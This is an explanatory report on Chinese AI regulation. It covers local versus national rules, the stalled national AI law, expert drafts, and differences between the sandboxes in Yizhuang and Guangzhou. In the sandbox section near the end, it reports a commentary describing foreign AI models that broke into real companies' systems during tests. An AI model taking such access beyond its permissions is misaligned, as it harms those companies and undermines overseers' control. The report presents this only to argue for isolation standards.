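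Proposing an idea first isn't enough to show that a province or city influenced national policy, because a ministry could have developed the same idea by itself. For example, Shanghai's filing proposal closely resembles the later national system, but the CAC already had its own filing system for algorithms, and the generative AI measures build on that system.

The national ethics rules of 2026 don't reuse Shenzhen's citywide committee either. Both they and the labelling measures build on earlier national texts.

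It is unclear whether any national document credits a local AI text as its model. The closest statement came in November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said the government would systematically sum up China's experience of governing AI while working on a national law, according to Caixin. That experience may include local statutes, but Wang didn't name any in the remarks Caixin reported.

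References to early warning help show whether local officials copy central language. On 31 July 2026 the same commission repeated Xi's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Chongqing's plan, issued the same day, doesn't mention early warning in its safety chapter. Local officials evidently don't insert every central phrase where it would be expected, though Chongqing may have finished its text before Xi's speech.

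#### Why trials suit drones better than chatbots

Local governments have acted first in other parts of AI, as Shenzhen and Shaanxi did with delivery drones. Delivery drones fly fixed routes, so a city can close a route if something goes wrong, and people elsewhere are not affected. But a chatbot launched in Shenzhen is available in Gansu the same day, which may be why ministries wrote detailed rules for chatbots themselves.

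In Heilmann's account, experiments worked well where officials and new businesses both stood to gain, but they largely failed to provide social goods, which need public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. Safety testing looks more like a social good, because the company and the city pay for the test while much of the benefit goes to people who live elsewhere.

A trial also needs someone to evaluate it. According to 瞭望, Shenzhen's congress inspected how the city was carrying out its AI regulation and found that it was better at publishing lists of possible uses for AI than at putting them into practice. Later city policies took up the congress's advice. 瞭望 doesn't report any findings on the ethics or risk assessment duties. Without such findings, national lawmakers can't learn from Shenzhen whether its safety duties work, although they can learn how to promote AI.

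### Did local policies foreshadow national ones?

Ng suggested in 2024 that local policies "could be some indication" of future national ones. Over the next two years, national bodies did issue new rules or standards on ethics, testing and labelling, all subjects included in Concordia AI's comparison of local policies.

But anyone reading only national documents could have made the same forecast. By May 2024 the central government already had a general procedure for ethics review, labelling duties for deepfakes and a technical document on testing generative AI. The local policies would have improved the forecast only if they had pointed to a new national requirement. Alignment was the best candidate, but it was still not a national duty by December 2026.

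The rollout of ethics review is closer to Tsai and Lin's account. MIIT wrote the measures and then had selected cities try them out, so the ministry chose the subject and timetable of the cities' experiments.

The 2026 drafts are a fairer test of Concordia AI's suggestion, because China has no national AI law yet. If a future national bill included Hangzhou's assessments for open-source technology, local influence would be a reasonable explanation. If the bill included Jiangsu's duty to explain decisions, that would be weaker evidence, because the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already lets people ask for an explanation of some automated decisions.

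### What a missing clause means

A gap in a local policy may mean that officials neglected a subject, that the subject belongs to the central government, or that a national rule already covers it. Asking whether the province could have added the missing clause, and whether the clause would have changed anything, can help distinguish these cases.

| Missing clause | Could a province add it? | Does a national rule cover it? | Likely reason for the gap |
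|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on public AI content | Yes | Yes | A local clause would add little |
| Who pays when AI injures someone | Only to a limited extent | Partly, through general civil law | Reserved to the centre |
| A treaty on accepting foreign safety tests | Not without authorisation | No | Reserved to the centre |
| Tests for help with biological or cyber attacks | Yes, in a local regulation | Only in voluntary documents | Neglect or lack of expertise |
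| A deadline for reporting AI failures | Yes, in a local regulation | Only for some incidents, such as data leaks | Neglect or lack of expertise |

Shanghai's 2023 measures came after the national labelling duties, so leaving labels out made little difference. Both cities' 2022 regulations came before those duties, but the CAC had already published a draft in January 2022, so legislators had good reason to wait.

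Local officials interviewed by 瞭望 accept that some subjects need national law, including liability, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rules. The article also lists copyright in training data as a matter for national law, although Hangzhou tries to allow some flexibility on it in its draft.

The gaps in the last two rows of the table are harder to excuse. Nothing obvious stops a provincial congress from requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities or report serious failures, and no general national duty already covers these requirements. The gap may not matter much in Gansu, which has few developers of advanced models, but it matters more in Shanghai, which has both the developers and a laboratory with suitable tests.

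A local safety clause can also repeat national rules without adding to them. Jiangsu's draft, for example, restates the national duties on filing and labelling, which creates no new obligation for companies there. Repeating a duty could still have a practical effect if a draft added fines, but it is unclear whether any draft would.

### The national AI law

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Progress since then has been uneven.

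| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | The State Council's annual plans list a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature |
| 2025 | The plan drops the draft law and refers to legislation for the "sound development" of AI |
| May 2026 | The plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation |
| July 2026 | The planning agency promises to advance AI legislation |
| November 2026 | The agency again promises faster work, and the legislature's session ends without an AI law |

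Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led one of the expert drafts, argued that the new wording in 2025 made room for a wider set of laws on data, algorithms and particular uses of AI, even though the change looked like a retreat. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* reports Zhang's view and largely supports it, but predicts something less sweeping than the European Union's AI Act.

Both interpretations fit what came next. The 2026 plan restored the idea of a comprehensive law but kept the plan for separate laws. 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) reports that the national legislature's plan only called for departments to research and draft, with a review "as appropriate" (视情安排审议). The planning agency's July statement was a pledge rather than a bill. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) reports it alongside plans to reduce waste in building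 computing infrastructure.

#### The expert drafts

Academics have filled some of the gap with drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one, and Zhang's group at the China University of Political Science and Law produced another. According to Ng, both contain provisions relevant to advanced AI, set special requirements for systems above a certain size and exempt some open-source AI.

Zhejiang University published a third expert draft of an AI law in autumn 2026. Five rounds of revision cut it from 174 articles to 99, in eight chapters, 红星新闻 (2026) reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protects users and responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

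None of these accounts explains what the drafts would leave to provinces, but the existing rules on legislation partly answer the question. If a national law set a list of high-risk uses, a conflicting list in Jiangsu would become void. Shenzhen might keep more of its approach through its special economic zone powers. Provinces could still write detailed procedures, run inspections and pay for testing facilities, unless the law gave those tasks to someone else.

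A national law could also strengthen the central government's authority over the provinces, because the generative AI measures are only a ministry-level rule. 检察日报's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) quotes the lawyer Zeng Lin as saying that courts can use the measures to judge whether a company took proper care, but not as the direct basis for a copyright ruling. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants lawmakers to move filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law when the time is right. Those duties would then clearly outrank provincial regulations, which they don't always do now.

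### More local freedom or uniform rules?

Zhi also makes the main case for letting local governments continue. AI in a hospital and AI in a video game carry different risks, and a single law covering both may be too general to help with either. Zhi argues in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) that local statutes and pilots can provide experience for a later national law. A bad rule in one city also does less damage than a bad national rule, and a city can correct it sooner.

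The value of that experience depends on where the trials take place. *Policy Experimentation in China*, a study of trials since 1980, found that more than 80% were in places with above-average economic development. Local politicians also put extra resources into the trials to help them succeed, and the central government didn't fully account for either problem when it drew lessons from them. An AI testing scheme that works in Shanghai, with its laboratories and large companies, might fail in Guizhou for lack of people to run it.

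In 2025 Quan Heng, a Shanghai delegate to the national legislature, and several other deputies called for a national AI law with prohibited, high-risk and lower-risk categories. According to Geopolitechs, they argued that local regulations, such as Shanghai's, rank too low and can't deal with uses of AI that cross regional borders.

Sandboxes show the problem in practice. 杨晋辉 (2026), in *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒*, a commentary for the newspaper Economic Daily, compares two of them:

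| | Yizhuang, a district of Beijing | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Companies that pass checks on their credit record and technical safety | One-person companies, automatically |
| What they must submit | A plan for the pilot | No application |
| Supervision | Throughout the trial | No site visits unless there is a complaint, a special inspection or a lead to check |
| First violation | Not described | No penalty |

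A company that has completed one of these trials may have to start again in another province. The commentary describes this mainly as a burden on business and proposes national rules for entering, running and leaving a sandbox, with more specific rules for each field. According to the commentary, the local trials have also filled gaps, for example through Yizhuang's registration cards for virtual performers.

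The differences also matter for safety. Guangzhou's light supervision may suit one person selling AI-written advertisements, but it would be poorly suited to testing an agent that can operate a company's computers. The commentary opens with foreign AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests, and calls for national standards on isolating AI systems and limiting their permissions. This kind of isolation is a technical sandbox, which physically or digitally contains a model. A regulatory sandbox only changes how officials treat the company, so a product can be in one without being contained.

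Companies would probably like the commentary's proposal for national recognition best, since it would let a product that passed a trial in one place be sold everywhere. That would save repeated work, but it would also let companies choose the easiest sandbox in the country. National minimum standards would have to come first. Otherwise, Guangzhou's rules for one-person companies could become the safety standard in Beijing.
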